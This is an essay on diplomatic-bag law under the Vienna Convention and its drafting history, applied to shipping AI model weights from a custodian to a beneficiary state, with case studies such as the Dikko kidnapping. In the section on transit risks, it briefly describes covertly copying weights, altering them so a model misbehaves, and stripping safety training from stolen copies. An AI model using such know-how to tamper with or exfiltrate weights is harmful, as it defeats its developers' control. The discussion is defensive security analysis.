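# The Diplomatic Bag, State Property in Transit and the Delivery of AI Weights

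## The diplomatic bag and the problem of delivering AI weights

A diplomatic bag is one or more marked packages that a government uses to send official papers and equipment to and from its embassies. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), or VCDR, bars the authorities of other countries from opening or detaining it. The treaty has 193 parties, according to the United Nations' status list. The law sets no limit on the bag's size or weight, so it can be an envelope, a crate or a shipping container, as Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, explains in *Diplomatic couriers and diplomatic bags*.

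In diplomatic law, the sending state is the one that dispatches the bag, the receiving state is the one on whose territory the embassy stands, and a transit state is any country the bag crosses on the way. A mission is an embassy or a state's permanent office at an international organization. These labels stay the same when an embassy sends a bag home, because the bag still belongs to the sending state.

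The contents of a diplomatic bag are supposed to be documents or articles for official use, and the international lawyer Eileen Denza, in *Draft Articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier* (2020), mentions cipher machines and photocopiers as examples. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier* (1989), a proposed treaty from the United Nations' body of legal experts that never came into force, treat the visible marks on the outside as the bag's essential feature. A marked package with the wrong things inside is still a diplomatic bag, and the law still protects it. HMRC's *FCO guide on diplomatic bags*, a British note to foreign embassies in London, specifies an official seal in wax, metal or plastic and an addressed tag or label. A crate without seals, like the one that held a kidnapped Nigerian ex-minister at Stansted Airport in 1984,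 does not qualify.

### Who carries it

A professional courier travels with the bag and a document that gives the number of packages, and nobody may arrest or detain the courier on the job. A state can also appoint a courier for a single trip, but that person's protection ends when they hand over the bag. The captain of a scheduled commercial flight may also take charge of a bag, but does not become a courier or get a courier's personal protection. Someone from the embassy collects the bag directly from the captain.

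Many diplomatic bags travel without anyone accompanying them. The 2007 edition of the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Handbook* describes most U.S. pouches (the American word for bags) as unaccompanied, while a courier or another authorized official travels with the classified ones. The rest go by air cargo, air mail or commercial courier. The International Law Commission records that the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, rejected a separate category for diplomatic bags in 1979, so postal services treat bags like other letter mail unless they have agreed to treat them better.

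### Why states leave it closed

States tolerate sealed boxes crossing their borders because they send such boxes themselves. An embassy is not much use if it cannot report home or take instructions in confidence, and Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (2009), calls secure communication probably the most essential diplomatic immunity.

The rule depends on reciprocity, because no international police force enforces it. Nearly every government both sends and receives diplomats, and its people abroad are, in Denza's phrase, "in a sense hostages" to its good behavior. A government that opens other states' bags can expect trouble with its own. Article 47 of the VCDR allows a mild form of reciprocity by letting a receiving state apply a provision restrictively to a state that does the same to it.

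However, reciprocity is limited because a government can retaliate only for interference it discovers. Denza notes that those who interfered with couriers' despatches traditionally did so covertly and denied it if discovered. States have lived with this for centuries when sending letters, but it is much harder to live with for AI weights because of how copying works.

### Inviolability, immunity and the cargo door

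People tend to confuse immunity with inviolability. Immunity protects diplomats from the courts. Under Article 31 of the VCDR, the receiving state cannot prosecute a diplomat, and with a few exceptions its courts cannot hear civil claims against one either. Inviolability bars physical interference, so police may not enter the embassy, seize its archives or arrest its diplomats. People often forget that it also requires the state to protect against interference by others. The International Law Commission explains that, for couriers, a state must both restrain its own officials and take reasonable steps to stop anyone else from interfering.

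The difference matters for goods in transit. If a state's property is immune only from the enforcement of court judgments, a creditor cannot use the courts to seize it, but that immunity does not stop a customs officer from looking inside. The VCDR itself uses the terms a little loosely (it calls an embassy's furnishings "immune from search"), so it is safer to check exactly what a rule forbids than to rely on the term it uses.

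Both are legal promises that workers at a loading dock have to keep. Vince Crawley, who wrote about the American courier service after working for its parent bureau, reports that some airport security staff do not know the treaty and that others know it but are unwilling to follow it. The service therefore adds physical protection. Its couriers, who number just over 100, keep what they call "eyes-on" control of the packages. Ideally, a courier and an escort count the packages into the aircraft's hold, the courier boards, the escort watches until the cargo door closes and the plane leaves, and another escort is waiting on the tarmac at the destination. Stratfor, which publishes geopolitical analysis, explains that thieves might grab a pouch and that spies might secretly examine one and put it back.

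The couriers pride themselves on not having lost a pouch in a century. That record is impressive, but it covers only losses. A pouch that someone had opened, photographed and resealed would have arrived on time and counted as a success.

### A different cargo

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a usable copy and suitable computers can run the model. Suppose several states want to ensure that one of them, the beneficiary state, will get a model if an agreed condition is met. They give the weights to a custodian, a body that holds them in trust in a host state until the condition is met. A copy must then get from the custodian's vault to the beneficiary state.

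Every delivery route crosses territory that someone else controls. Even between neighboring countries, the copy has to leave the host state, whose government may by then regret the arrangement. Between distant countries, it will probably also pass through foreign airports or cables. The custodian has no diplomatic bag of its own, because bags belong to states (the United Nations and its agencies have equivalent rights under separate treaties). One possible route is for the beneficiary state's embassy in the host state to send the copy home in its bag.

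It is not obvious whether a drive full of weights belongs in a diplomatic bag. The FCDO notes that "official use" has no definition. The U.S. Department of State tells its staff that the pouch is for protecting diplomatic and national security information and is not meant for items of great monetary value, but weights could easily fit both descriptions.

Several things can go wrong between the vault and the beneficiary:

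- A state along the route can block the delivery by refusing passage, confiscating the drive or cutting the connection. The beneficiary will at least know that something has happened.
- It can delay the delivery. If the release condition was some kind of emergency, a few weeks may be as bad as a refusal, and models go out of date in any case.
- Someone can copy the weights. Everything then arrives, on time and intact.
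- Someone can alter them, changing some of the numbers so that the model fails or misbehaves. The trade publication SecurityWeek gives the example of a factory, where manipulated weights could disrupt production without anyone having stolen anything. Tampering of this sort has a Cold War precedent in hardware. In 1984, as Crawley recounts, security officers at the American embassy in Moscow found that locally bought electric typewriters contained devices that recorded every keystroke, and couriers have brought in tested equipment from home ever since.
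- Someone can substitute another file altogether. A blank drive would be a crude version. An older or weaker model that passes a quick trial would be a better one.

The International Law Commission gave several reasons why a state should not detain a diplomatic bag, even without opening it. Detention disrupts the timetable, leaves the bag with people who may be unable to guard it, and raises the suspicion that someone has secretly examined the contents. The time needed for a secret examination depends on the size of the contents.

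### How big, and how fast

Take a model with one trillion parameters (a parameter is one of the numbers) and store each in one byte. That makes a trillion bytes, or one terabyte, and a pocket-sized drive holds it. A byte is eight bits, so over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second the transfer takes

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{10^{10} \text{ bits per second}} = 800 \text{ seconds},$$

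or a little over 13 minutes. At one gigabit a second it takes about two and a quarter hours, and at 100 megabits most of a day. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles all of this. Real connections seldom run at full speed from end to end, so these are best cases, but being off by a factor of two or three would not change the picture.

The example is close to real models. *FlashBoot* (2026), a paper on loading large models quickly, reports tests with a model whose weights took up 217 gigabytes on each processor. The setup split the model four ways, which suggests about 870 gigabytes in all. The machine's internal link could move one processor's share in about 1.2 seconds, but the loading software spent over 97% of its time on other things, which implies a real loading time of more than 40 seconds.

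The drive weighs a few ounces and fits easily in a diplomatic bag. The standard American pouch takes a single item of up to 13 by 16 by 26 inches, weighing up to 66 pounds if sent as air cargo, according to the U.S. Department of State.

A thief could also copy the weights quickly. Reading a terabyte from a drive at one gigabyte a second takes under 17 minutes, so an official who takes a bag away for half an hour to check the paperwork could have time to copy everything on the drive inside. If the drive is encrypted and the key travels separately, copying takes just as long, but the official gets only encrypted data.

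While the weights stay in the vault, their size protects them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a defense called egress limiting, in which the operator of a data center caps the total amount of data that can leave it. If the cap is 10 gigabytes, an attacker can steal at most 10 gigabytes of data by any method, which is one percent of the terabyte in the example. To make a delivery, the custodian has to give up this protection and let the whole terabyte out.

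### Losing a drive and losing a copy

When a government ships a painting, an aircraft part or a load of uranium, the main fear is that the shipment will not arrive. If it didn't, the owner would no longer have it and would usually know it was missing.

If a drive carrying AI weights is lost in transit, the custodian can make another copy for the price of a new drive and a second trip. Producing the weights costs far more. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the RAND researcher described weights as the culmination of many costly inputs, and cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who copies the drive gets the product of all that spending, while the owner still has everything it had before.

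The owner also cannot get the stolen copy back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has deliberately published it, and that users can get around its safeguards by training it further. The same is true of a stolen copy, except that the thief has no reason to announce it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says that a thief can remove the safety training and that the developer no longer has any say over who uses the model or what for. RAND observes that an owner can keep weights in one place and secure them there, which is not true of research know-how. The owner loses that advantage once a single copy is stolen.

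The theft may also go undetected. SecurityWeek describes advanced attackers who get into a system, copy the weights and leave without altering the original file.

How much this matters depends on the model. If the weights are public, there is nothing to steal. Özcan and colleagues see openly published models rapidly closing the gap with closed ones, so the value of a stolen copy probably falls fairly quickly. But states presumably would not place a model in trust if they expected to find it online.

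This changes which failures the custodian should worry about. It can usually repair a loss or delay by sending another copy, and blocking prevents delivery altogether mainly when every route runs through the same unfriendly government. The beneficiary can detect an altered or substituted file if it has a trustworthy fingerprint to check it against. But sending the weights again cannot undo unauthorized copying. Because a state can't retaliate for a theft it hasn't noticed, reciprocity also offers no protection against copying that goes undetected.

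Several kinds of evidence bear on how to prevent this, and each supports different conclusions. Treaty texts and drafting records show what states promised and what they refused to promise, and membership lists show which states a treaty binds. Reported incidents and seizures show how protection fails, though only in the cases that came to light. Government policies show what officials say they would do, while proposals show only what their proponents think might work. Court rulings settle particular disputes, often about property unlike weights. Existing arrangements for uranium or missile records show that states can cooperate over sensitive cargo, and technical tests show whether a seal or a cipher held up under test conditions.

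## What the treaties and their drafting records say about the bag

Article 27 of the VCDR is about an embassy's right to communicate. The bag, which first appears in the third of the article's seven paragraphs, is one means of communication. This matters for a drive full of weights, which is valuable cargo but not obviously a message.

### Free communication, codes and radios

Paragraph 1 of the VCDR article requires the receiving state to permit and protect a mission's free communication "for all official purposes". The mission may use all appropriate means, including couriers and messages in code or cipher, to communicate with its own government and that government's other missions and consulates, wherever they are.

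The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities with commentaries* (1958), on which states based the treaty, says that a mission may also communicate freely with international organizations, other governments' missions and its own nationals. But it mentions couriers and ciphers only for communication between a mission and its own government, including that government's other missions and consulates. This poses a problem for delivering weights to a custodian, who belongs to none of these.

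Under older practice, a mission could freely choose its means of communication only when communicating with its government and that government's consulates in the same country. Air travel changed this, and by 1958 embassies were sending despatches through intermediate posts without routing everything through the foreign ministry. The Commission worded the rule to allow it.

Paragraph 1 ends with an exception that lets a mission install and use a wireless transmitter only with the receiving state's consent. Denza calls this probably the most controversial issue at the 1961 conference in Vienna. Only technologically advanced states operated transmitters then, and others feared that embassies would broadcast propaganda from buildings the local authorities could not enter. The Commission had expected missions to ask for permission, but thought that the receiving state must grant it to any mission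 that followed the ordinary regulations. A committee of the conference voted, against the wishes of all the major states, to require both consent and "proper arrangements" under local law. The full conference dropped the reference to arrangements, which might have implied a right to inspect the equipment, but kept the consent requirement, which does not apply to the bag.

Paragraph 2 makes the mission's official correspondence inviolable and defines it as all correspondence relating to the mission and its functions. The Commission added this paragraph in 1958 to protect letters whether or not they traveled in a bag.

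### Why the ban comes before the contents

Paragraph 3 bans opening or detaining the bag. Paragraph 4 then sets the rules on marks and contents, permitting diplomatic documents or articles intended for official use.

Denza explains that the drafters chose this order to avoid any suggestion that a bag loses its protection if the sending state puts items in it that the treaty does not allow. If the paragraphs were reversed, a customs officer could argue that a bag with a pistol inside was not a diplomatic bag, and could open it to check.

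This was a change from earlier custom. Before 1961, as Denza recounts, a receiving state that suspected a bag could challenge the courier. The sending state then had to either take the bag back unopened or let officials of both states inspect it together. The Commission debated at length whether to keep this option. It acknowledged in its 1958 commentary that foreign ministries had sometimes allowed a bag to be opened, with someone from the mission present, when they had serious grounds for suspicion. But it attached "overriding importance" to keeping the bag closed. Delegates in Vienna proposed numerous amendments, but the conference kept the absolute rule.

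The two paragraphs therefore bind different states. The sending state must pack only what paragraph 4 permits. The receiving state must leave the bag closed even if it is sure that the sending state has packed something else, so it cannot check compliance without breaking its own obligation.

A government that suspects abuse can still complain or expel diplomats, since Article 9 lets it declare any of them unwelcome without giving reasons. Some governments seem to have considered going further. In comments that the United Nations collected from governments in 1987 and 1988, Australia opposed any right to challenge diplomatic bags, but added that in a flagrant and intolerable case a state could take appropriate action and be excused afterward. A host government that considered a model dangerous might reason the same way about a drive containing the model's weights.

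### Couriers and captains

Paragraphs 5 to 7 deal with the people who carry the bag, and give couriers a personal protection that airline captains do not get.

Alexander Yankov's *Eighth report on the status of the diplomatic courier* (1988) gives practical reasons for treating captains differently from couriers. A captain must fly the aircraft, so cannot watch the bag throughout the journey, and is not supposed to take it beyond the tarmac. The rule depends on the person's job, so a courier who flies the aircraft is still a courier. In 1958 the Commission noted that couriers quite often piloted aircraft meant for carrying bags, and saw no reason to treat them differently from couriers who drive cars.

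A mission has the right to collect a bag "directly and freely" from the captain. In 1989 the International Law Commission read this literally, to mean that the captain must hand the bag to the mission's official with no intermediary. The Commission also noted that some states entrust bags to other members of the crew.

### The consular bag

Consular bags have weaker protection. Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations (1963) has the same ban on opening and detention but keeps a version of the old challenge. If the authorities have serious reason to believe that a consular bag contains something improper, they may ask a representative of the sending state to open it in front of them. If the sending state refuses, the bag is returned to its place of origin. The wording on contents is also a little stricter. In the English text reprinted in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1988), East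 Germany's law gazette, articles must be "intended exclusively for official use", while the VCDR does not include the word "exclusively".

The challenge does not entitle the authorities to keep the bag or to open it themselves. If they challenged a consular bag containing a drive and the sending state refused to open it, the drive would go back to the consulate, delayed but undamaged. Consenting might be worse for the sending state, because an official who looked into the open bag would see the drive but learn nothing about the files on it, and the obvious next request would be to plug it in.

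Few states need to run this risk, because Article 35 also lets a consulate use diplomatic bags. Australia told the United Nations that it knew of no government that used consular bags. Yankov found that most bilateral consular treaties make the consular bag fully inviolable. Several states tried to claim a right to challenge diplomatic bags as well, through reservations, which are statements a state makes when joining a treaty to change how the treaty applies to it. Australia formally objected in 1983.

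### The attempt at one rule for every bag

In 1976 the UN General Assembly, concerned about continuing violations, asked the Commission to study a protocol on couriers and bags. In 1979 the Commission appointed Yankov, of Bulgaria, as special rapporteur to prepare the drafts. By then four treaties dealt with official bags: the VCDR, the consular convention, a 1969 convention on special missions (temporary delegations with a limited purpose) and a 1975 convention on missions to international organizations. Their rules on bags were nearly identical, but far fewer states had joined the 1969 and 1975 conventions.

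Yankov wanted a single regime for all bags. He thought protection should depend on the need to deliver confidential material quickly and unread, which is the same whichever office sends the bag. Three of the four treaties already made the bag completely inviolable, and the consular bag was the exception. He also argued that the growing number of violations called for comprehensive, detailed rules.

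Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United States disagreed. According to Denza, they held that states had deliberately given less protection to bags that were likely to carry less sensitive things. She agrees with them, and criticizes the Commission for basing a draft on Yankov's premise without first settling whether it was correct.

In the International Law Commission's *Comments and observations received from Governments* (1989), the United States replied that nearly every country used the bag constantly, with relatively few actual problems. The United States and Australia also complained that the Commission had not based the draft on any survey of state practice. This was a bit unfair to Yankov, who had analyzed more than a hundred bilateral consular conventions and a large body of national rules. But treaties and regulations are weak evidence of what customs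 officers do in practice, and he had much less information about that.

To attract reluctant states, an early draft let them exclude particular kinds of bag, but this opt-out clause drew further objections. Austria, which favoured consolidating the rules, thought the clause would undermine the whole effort. Australia expected couriers to have trouble remembering which rules applied in which country. The International Law Commission dropped the clause from the final text, which has 32 articles.

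The hardest fight was over draft article 28, on protection of the bag. In 1988 Yankov offered three versions:

- Alternative A made every bag inviolable and exempt from electronic examination. This was closest to what Bulgaria, East Germany and the Soviet Union had asked for.
- Alternative B did the same, but kept the right to challenge consular bags. West Germany and Switzerland had wanted to preserve that distinction.
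- Alternative C extended the challenge to every bag, including diplomatic ones. Britain, Brazil, Czechoslovakia, New Zealand, Spain and the Nordic countries were prepared to accept a rule of this kind.

The split followed Cold War lines only loosely. Czechoslovakia's position was closer to Britain's than to the Soviet Union's, and the United States, like the Soviet Union, wanted diplomatic bags to be exempt from examination. The Americans strongly opposed letting a receiving state demand that a bag be opened or sent home. They told the International Law Commission that relying on reciprocity to prevent misuse of this power could set off a circle of retaliation.

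The Commission adopted alternative B in 1989. Article 28 of its draft makes the bag "inviolable wherever it may be" and bars examination "directly or through electronic or other technical devices". The VCDR does not mention such devices, and governments have continued to disagree about scanning. Yankov had argued that it is difficult to prove that a scan leaves the contents secret, and that most states would not have comparable scanners in the foreseeable future. The argument is even stronger for data than for paper, because a state that does not know what a foreign device can read cannot judge what information a scan has exposed.

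The Commission then asked the General Assembly to call a conference and turn the draft into a treaty. Delegates held informal consultations from 1990 to 1992 but could not agree, above all on article 28. In November 1992 the General Assembly postponed the matter for three years. In December 1995 it brought the draft to the attention of member states and reminded them that they might codify the field "at an appropriate time in the future", but did not call a conference. According to Denza, a conference has never had the necessary support.

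The draft therefore binds no state. It may still be evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that states create by consistently acting as if they were bound. Denza thinks article 28 correctly described how practice had developed. I would put less weight on the uniform regime as a whole, because several members of the International Law Commission pointed out at the time that treating all bags alike did not necessarily reflect custom.

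### Marks, size and contents

The draft is more useful where it fills in details that Article 27 leaves open. Besides the usual labels and seals, the International Law Commission accepts padlocks or some other closure that the two states agree on. Seals help the sending state keep the contents confidential and give the receiving state evidence against a false accusation of tampering. A bag that travels without a courier should also show its destination and recipient, but it is still a diplomatic bag if the address is missing.

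Yankov's original draft would have had the sending and receiving states agree on a maximum size or weight for the bag. The Commission considered such agreements advisable and common in practice, but left the clause out because it might have implied that a state without an agreement had no right to send a bag. Switzerland proposed limiting the bag to "reasonable dimensions" in proportion to the importance of the mission. Yankov replied that this would invite subjective judgments that might be incompatible with the sovereign equality of states. Limits on size or weight would not affect a pocket-sized drive, but they could matter to a beneficiary that also wanted to bring home the computers to run the model.

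The Commission's list of permitted contents includes letters, reports and instructions, cipher equipment and its manuals, rubber stamps, wireless equipment, medals, books, pictures, cassettes, films and art objects. Draft article 25 would also have required the sending state to take measures to prevent anything improper from being sent. The Commission admitted that none of the four treaties provided a workable way to verify a bag's contents.

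### Is a drive of weights an article for official use?

Weights are not on the list, as one would expect from its date. Among the listed items, a drive of weights most resembles cassettes and films, which people value for the recording on them, and cipher equipment, which a government uses in its own work and does not want outsiders to examine.

The Commission seems to have accepted cassettes, along with the books and objets d'art, because a mission could use them to promote cultural relations. If so, the comparison with cassettes supports carrying a drive only if the drive's purpose also qualifies. Calling the file a document instead does not help much, because the VCDR permits "diplomatic documents", and a trillion model parameters are not diplomatic in any ordinary sense.

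Whether the drive qualifies depends on whose official use counts. If only the embassy's own use counts, the drive probably doesn't qualify, since the embassy will only send it home. It probably does if use by the sending state's government is enough.

The wording of the VCDR favors the broader reading. Article 36, on customs duties, covers articles "for the official use of the mission", while Article 27, written by the same drafters, refers only to "official use". The bag also carries embassy reports home for the ministry to use, so a rule that allowed only items for the embassy's use would make little sense. Denza adds that the sending state's own regulations define which articles count as official, so the state that benefits makes the initial decision.

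There is decent evidence on the other side. When the International Law Commission explained why bags should be free of customs duties, it treated their contents as articles for the official use of missions, consular posts and delegations. The United States likewise told the Commission that the bag protected items "for the official use of the mission". But neither was discussing this question, and both may have been thinking of the ordinary inbound bag.

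The broader reading is probably right, but it still requires official use by someone. A government would have a good case if it wanted to run the model in its ministries, but a much weaker one if it planned to pass the weights to a national AI company.

### Whose communication is it?

The custodian has no diplomatic bag of its own, even for items that a bag may properly carry. Article 27 lets a mission use couriers only to communicate with its own government and that government's other missions. The International Law Commission kept the same limit in the first article of its 1989 draft. This limit excludes a delivery from an outside custodian to a foreign government.

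That leaves the route through the beneficiary's embassy in the host state. Whether it complies with Article 27 depends on how one describes what the embassy does when it sends the drive home.

The beneficiary would argue that the drive belongs to its government once the embassy accepts it, and that paragraph 1 allows an embassy to send government property to its own capital. Embassies routinely forward things that outsiders give them, such as letters from other governments. Article 3 of the VCDR gives an open-ended list of a mission's functions, which includes protecting the sending state's interests in the receiving state. Collecting something that an agreement entitles the state to could easily count as protecting those interests.

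A reluctant host government would reply that the embassy is acting as a freight forwarder, since it has nothing to report, has no instructions to receive, and does not need a powerful AI model to do its work. Yankov described the bag as a tool for keeping a state in contact with its missions, and thought functional necessity both justified the bag's privileges and limited them. On this view, a government should not use the bag to import things its embassies do not need, even if it is owed them.

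The beneficiary has the stronger argument if the embassy takes possession of the drive for its government and the custodian's role ends at the handover. If the custodian still controls the drive and is only using the bag to transport it, the host's objection is hard to answer.

Because paragraph 3 comes before paragraph 4, however, the host may not open the bag even if it is right. The parties would argue about whether the beneficiary had misused its bag while the bag stayed closed. The drive is more exposed on the way from the vault to the embassy, when it is still ordinary cargo. Article 27 does not require an embassy to pack its bags on its own premises, so its staff could bring the labels and seals to the vault and close the package there.

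According to the International Law Commission, the sending state's authorities can choose anyone as a courier for a single trip, including someone who is not a diplomat. A beneficiary could therefore appoint one of the custodian's technicians, although the Commission's draft would have required the host's consent if the technician was one of its nationals. The Commission also accepted that several states may jointly appoint a courier in exceptional cases, which could help if more than one of them was entitled to a copy.

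The embassy may also send the bag to another of its government's missions instead of straight home. Greece wanted to remove communication between missions from the 1989 draft, arguing that it might lead to abuse, but Yankov kept it because the VCDR already allowed it. None of this helps a beneficiary with no mission or consulate in the host state, since nobody there can send a bag on its behalf.

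### Export law

If the host state had banned the export of advanced weights, an embassy that sent home a drive containing them would have a weak legal case. Article 41 of the VCDR requires people with diplomatic privileges to respect local law. The International Law Commission drew on it in drafting a similar duty for couriers, which applies in transit states as well as receiving states. Denza writes that a sending state's rules on official use should take account of the relevant import and export laws.

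This does not mean customs officers could stop the bag. In the 1980s Britain asked the Commission to specify that a bag may not contain anything whose import or possession is illegal in the receiving or transit state. Yankov answered that none of the four treaties contained such a restriction and that it went beyond their meaning. The Commission left it out of the final draft. Even the British proposal did not mention export.

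Article 36 of the VCDR lets officials inspect a diplomat's personal baggage, in the diplomat's presence, if they have serious grounds for presuming that it contains goods whose import or export the law prohibits. Article 27, which covers the diplomatic bag, has no similar exception. An embassy that sent a drive of AI weights out in its bag despite an export ban would violate the ban, but the host would still have no right to open the bag. If a diplomat carried the same drive in a suitcase, airport officials could find and confiscate it.

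The host state can remove most of these doubts before any weights reach the vault by licensing the export and agreeing in writing that a released drive is an article for the beneficiary's official use. The Commission noted that states remain free to agree on their own practices for bags, and an explicit promise would be much harder to dispute than the words "official use".

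## Recorded abuses and openings of diplomatic bags

Under Article 27, a customs officer who suspects that a diplomatic bag contains a weapon or a kidnapped person may not look inside. Some governments have let suspected bags through, while others have opened them anyway or argued that they were not really diplomatic bags. The most famous incident, the attempt to fly a Nigerian ex-minister out of Britain in a crate, did not involve a diplomatic bag.

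### The Dikko affair

Umaru Dikko was Nigeria's transport minister until the army seized power at the end of 1983. He fled to London, where he denied the new government's accusation that he had stolen $1 billion. At about 12:25 p.m. on July 5, 1984, kidnappers grabbed him outside his home and drove him away in a van. His personal assistant called the police 15 minutes later.

Leon Brittan, the Home Secretary, told the House of Commons the next morning what had followed. According to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, the police set a special watch at ports in case the kidnappers tried to take Dikko abroad. At about 4 p.m. two large crates arrived at Stansted Airport for loading onto a Nigerian Airways cargo plane. Officials opened them and found two people in each. Dikko lay unconscious in one, beside a man with drugs and syringes. The two men in the other were awake. The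 police arrested 17 people, including the three who had traveled in the crates with Dikko. (A parliamentary committee later gave the number as 27, possibly because the police had made more arrests by then.)

Charles David Morrow, the customs officer on duty at the cargo terminal, said in the BBC's *The foiled Nigerian kidnap plot* that the people delivering the crates did not want them listed on the aircraft's manifest. A Nigerian diplomat named Edet showed his passport, called the crates "diplomatic cargo" and said they held documents. Nobody on duty had dealt with a diplomatic bag before, so Morrow went to look up the procedure. Then a colleague came in with a police bulletin about a kidnapped Nigerian.

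Morrow phoned the Foreign Office and learned that a crate counted as a diplomatic bag only if it had the right words on the outside and an accredited courier with the right papers. These crates had neither. Edet watched the cargo manager lift the first lid, then ran about five yards across the airfield before he saw that nobody was chasing him and stopped.

The same day, Nigerian air traffic controllers recalled a British Caledonian airliner to Lagos, where military police surrounded and seized it, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, 1984). In *Extradition and Asylum in International Law Revisited*, the law lecturer H. A. Amankwah describes this as a response to Britain's detention of the Nigerian cargo plane at Stansted. Geoffrey Howe, the British Foreign Secretary, said that Nigeria had given no adequate reason. Nigeria released the airliner on July 7, after Britain had protested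 in both capitals (Hansard, July 9, 1984).

The Nigerian government denied involvement but refused to let the police interview its diplomats. Howe then ordered two of them, including Edet, to leave within seven days (Hansard, July 12, 1984). Nigeria recalled its high commissioner (the equivalent of an ambassador between Commonwealth countries), and Howe said it would be inappropriate for the commissioner to return. Howe also said he saw no reason for Nigeria to retaliate, but it expelled two British diplomats, according to Talking Drums (1984), a magazine that covered the affair closely. Dikko had been on his way to an interview with the magazine when the kidnappers took him.

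In 1985, three Israelis and a Nigerian intelligence officer pleaded guilty to kidnapping Umaru Dikko. An Old Bailey judge gave them prison terms totaling 46 years, according to Talking Drums' *Complete Coverage of the "Umaru Dikko Affair"*. The Nigerian had earlier claimed diplomatic immunity, without success. Britain and Nigeria took two years to restore full diplomatic relations.

### Why the crates were not diplomatic bags

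The popular account of Umaru Dikko's kidnapping is inaccurate. The historian Max Siollun, in *Umaru Dikko, the man who was nearly spirited away*, writes that the kidnappers labeled the crate "diplomatic baggage" and claimed immunity for its contents, and that Nigerian officials protested when customs wanted to open it. In this version, Britain broke the rule against opening diplomatic bags to rescue Dikko.

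Brittan told the Commons that no rule had been broken. The crates were addressed from the Nigerian high commission in London to the Ministry of External Affairs in Lagos, but they were not marked as diplomatic bags, and there was no courier with a document stating the number of packages. He added that the high commission "did not contend for a single moment" that the crates were diplomatic bags.

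Brittan had an obvious interest in saying this, since British officials had opened the crates. But Morrow's account agrees with his about the missing marks and papers. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee also found that the Nigerian official with the crates, who held a diplomatic passport but had no diplomatic status in Britain, did not protest when customs asked to open them. The legend may have started when Edet, a diplomat, called the cargo diplomatic at the loading dock, but his mission never made that legal claim.

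The missing marks were the stronger of Brittan's two grounds, because Article 27 requires visible marks on every diplomatic bag, while many bags lawfully travel without a courier. One member of Parliament asked Brittan to confirm that officials could never have opened the crates if the kidnappers had marked them properly. Brittan replied that the investigation would consider such matters.

A package can thus lose its protection because of defective paperwork, even if it really is on its way from an embassy to its own government. An embassy official who arrived at an airport with AI weights on a drive in a plain case, and only a diplomatic passport to support the claim that it was official, would be in much the same position as Edet, and a host government looking for an excuse would have one. Sealing and labeling the bag at the vault and giving the courier correct papers would prevent this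 with little effort. The beneficiary should also keep the bag on the aircraft's manifest, because the attempt to keep the crates off it was one of the things that made Morrow suspicious.

### Opening a bag to save a life

Italy had faced a harder case 20 years earlier, in November 1964, when officials at Rome's Fiumicino airport heard moaning from a trunk that bore a diplomatic label and an address in Cairo. Police opened it and found a drugged Israeli, Mordechai Louk, who had worked for Egyptian intelligence. Italy expelled Egyptian diplomats over the affair. Article 27 contains no exception for kidnapped people, but few governments, if any, would argue that Italy should have let the trunk be loaded onto the plane.

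After the Dikko affair, members of Parliament asked whether Britain would open a diplomatic bag in a similar case. Howe said on July 9 that the government would always treat a danger to human life as "of the utmost importance". The government gave a fuller answer in its 1985 review of the VCDR, which the FCDO still cites in its guidance. It said that if there was good evidence that a bag's contents might endanger national security or anyone's personal safety, Britain would "not hesitate to take the necessary action", including opening the bag. The government based this position on an overriding right of self-defense or the duty to protect human life.

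The duty to protect life is a more convincing basis than self-defense. In *The Abuse of Diplomatic Privileges and Immunities* (1985), the international lawyer Rosalyn Higgins discussed violence from inside embassies and doubted that the international law on self-defense applied at all when one state's representatives attacked people on another state's territory. Higgins had advised the Foreign Affairs Committee during its inquiry into diplomatic abuses, so she knew the government's arguments well.

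The rescue argument depends on a person being in danger inside the bag, so it does not apply directly to a drive containing weights. The "national security" wording is a bigger problem for a beneficiary, because a reluctant host could adopt it almost unchanged. The host could also claim to have good evidence, since it would know exactly what the custodian had handed over. The wording is one government's policy and does not appear in the treaty, but that government depends heavily on the protection of its own bags.

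### The Libyan bags of 1984

Less than three months before the Dikko kidnapping, Britain had let suspicious diplomatic bags leave the country. On April 17, 1984, someone fired from the windows of the Libyan embassy in London at demonstrators outside and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. Britain broke off relations on April 22 and gave the Libyans a week to leave. When they came out on April 27, officials questioned them and searched them electronically, but neither opened nor scanned their bags. British investigators found weapons in the empty building three days later. British intelligence officials believed that the gun that killed Fletcher had already left the country in a bag, according to Christine Nelson's law review article *"Opening" Pandora's Box* (1988).

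Higgins explains that Libya had joined the VCDR with a reservation that let it challenge suspicious diplomatic bags, much as the law allows for consular ones. Britain had not objected to the reservation, so it could apply the same rule to Libya's bags, even though Libya had never used it. The press assumed that the treaty had prevented the government from acting, and ministers did not correct this. The Foreign Office's legal adviser confirmed to the committee that the decision not to search had been political.

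It isn't clear how much a challenge would have achieved. The reservation allowed Britain to send a bag back to its place of origin, which was the London embassy that Britain was closing. Britain also had good reason for caution, because some 8,000 British citizens were living in Libya. Higgins observes that a government's willingness to use its lawful remedies depends largely on whether it thinks its citizens abroad are at risk. She adds that governments sometimes find it convenient to let people think a decision was legally required.

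The Libyan bags left London five days after diplomatic relations had ended, amid public outrage over a murder, and Britain still did not interfere with them. This timing is encouraging for a beneficiary of AI weights, because an embassy that already had the drive could reasonably hope to get it out during a similar period of grace. But a state with fewer citizens and interests abroad than Britain might not show the same restraint.

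### Trucks and containers

Large consignments cause a different kind of dispute, over whether something so big can be a diplomatic bag. In 1984 the Soviet Union sent a sealed nine-ton truck to Switzerland and claimed the whole vehicle as a bag. Nelson recounts that Swiss officials, who considered 450 pounds the maximum, allowed the truck to continue to Geneva under seal but would not let anyone unload it. The Soviets refused to reveal what was inside and eventually drove it away.

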